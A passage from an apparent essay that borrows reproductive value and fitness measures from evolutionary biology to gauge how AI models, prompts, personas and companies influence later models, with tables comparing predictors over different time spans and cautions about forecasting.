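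The open model has 98 percent of the copies but only 30 percent of the influence, because most copies never become the basis of another model. *Natural selection at multiple scales* (2024) discusses a similar case where organisms can either send offspring to new habitats or invest in surviving where they are. We have to weight each migrant by its expected contribution to the future population, which is lower if it may die before establishing itself. A downloaded model that its owner tries once and forgets is like a migrant that dies before settling, since neither contributes to later generations.

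The free chatbot resembles a sterile worker in an insect colony. *A mathematical formalism for natural selection with arbitrary spatial and genetic structure* (2018) gives such a worker a reproductive value of zero because it cannot pass on its genes. The worker can still help its relatives reproduce, and the chatbot's earnings might likewise pay for training its company's other models. A real chatbot that popular would probably also have some influence of its own, since users would post its answers online.

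The teacher would be the hardest to detect from outside. It has no public record of its parentage, outsiders can't examine its weights, and PhyloLM can't compare it with other models unless someone lets investigators query it. Influence is therefore likely to be least visible when it is concentrated in models that companies keep private.

### Choosing a measure by what it predicts

One way to choose among the measures is to prefer the one that best predicts a unit's share of a later population over a stated time span. We first have to say how we will count that later population. Suppose we count compute, and credit the compute of each new model to the models it inherited from. If a fraction q of today's use is still going to the same models at the later date, then a model's expected share is

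q × (present share of compute) + (1 − q) × (successor influence)

Like Crewe and colleagues' formula, this adds an individual's own survival to its share in its offspring.

| Use still going to the same models | Open model | Paid model | Free chatbot | Unreleased teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16.5% | 29% | 45% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 25% | 25% | 27.5% |
| 10% | 28.5% | 21% | 5% | 45.5% |

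The free chatbot leads when q is above about 53 percent, and the teacher leads when it is below that. If developers each year replace models that account for half of the compute in use, the teacher takes the lead after about eleven months. Present compute is therefore the better predictor for next month, while influence is better for a few years from now.

*The long-lasting legacy of reproduction* (Young, Chesterton and colleagues, 2023) reports this kind of test on people, using records from two Swiss parishes to estimate the genetic contributions of 2,230 people about ten generations after they were born. The number of grandchildren explained 57 percent of the variation in those contributions, the number of children who reached adulthood 32 percent, the number of children 28 percent, and lifespan 13 percent. If models behave similarly, time in service will be a weak predictor of long-term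 influence, and it will be worth waiting to see which of a model's descendants have descendants of their own. Most of Granite 3.1's children on Hugging Face had no children of their own.

The rule gives different answers for different units. These answers are judgments, because nobody has yet done for AI what Young and colleagues did for the Swiss parishes.

| Unit | Best measure over weeks or months | Best measure over several generations |
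|---|---|---|
| Weight file | Compute or running instances | Share of later models' starting weights |
| Instance | Expected time left to run | None, unless someone copies its notes |
| Prompt | Number of agents that use it | Number of edited copies that people edit again |
| Persona | Number of conversations in which it appears | Number of further personas that each one leads to |
| Trait in training data | Share of the text that passes the filters | That share, adjusted for how readily new models acquire the trait |
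| Company | Revenue, or compute left over for growth | Number of teams in any company that use its methods |

The simulated market provides a check for prompts. Profit predicted which prompts would have descendants, except in the neutral condition, where no measure could have predicted it. We can therefore also use the rule to tell when there is no selection to measure.

A company's present share can be a poor predictor of its later share, even over a short period. Anthropic's share of the combined Anthropic and OpenAI run rate roughly doubled in ten months. Growth rates may predict better, but they also change. Over several generations, it may be better to follow a company's methods than the company itself, since the methods can spread to rivals.

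One objection to using influence is that we can know it only afterward. In a population with two parents per individual, Reid and colleagues expect genetic contributions to settle after roughly log₂N generations, where N is the population size, or about ten generations for a population of 1,000. Models don't inherit so regularly, but if the same figure held for them and a generation lasted six months, we would have to wait five years. Most of the original models would be out of use by then, and any advice about which of them to regulate would come too late.

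Fisher's definition offers a partial answer, because it concerns the average for a class of individuals rather than the fate of any one. Biologists can estimate such averages from family trees or from the survival and reproduction rates of each class (Borger, Komdeur and colleagues, 2023, *The estimation of reproductive values from pedigrees*). We could do the same with past models. If open models of a certain size had each supplied an average of 2 percent of what later models inherited, we could forecast the same for a new one. If the new model then supplied 3 percent, it would have done 50 percent better than expected for its class. Crewe and colleagues define fitness in essentially this way, as the proportion by which an individual exceeds or falls short of the value predicted for its class.

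Such forecasts can be right on average and still wrong about most individual models. Song sparrows with above-average reproductive success made correspondingly larger contributions on average, but success explained less than half of the variation. The forecasts would also fail if conditions changed. Young and colleagues report that in one population of house sparrows, lifetime reproductive success explained only 0 to 4 percent of the variation in long-term contributions, possibly because the population had crashed in the meantime. A financial crash that closed half of the AI laboratories could have the same effect.

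If we choose the measure after seeing the result, we also risk mistaking a chance match for evidence that the fittest models won. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so if four unrelated measures each ranked them at random, there would be about a 16 percent chance that at least one matched the final order exactly. To avoid this mistake, we should choose the measure using one set of models and test it on a later set, with the unit, the time span and the way of counting the later population all fixed in advance.
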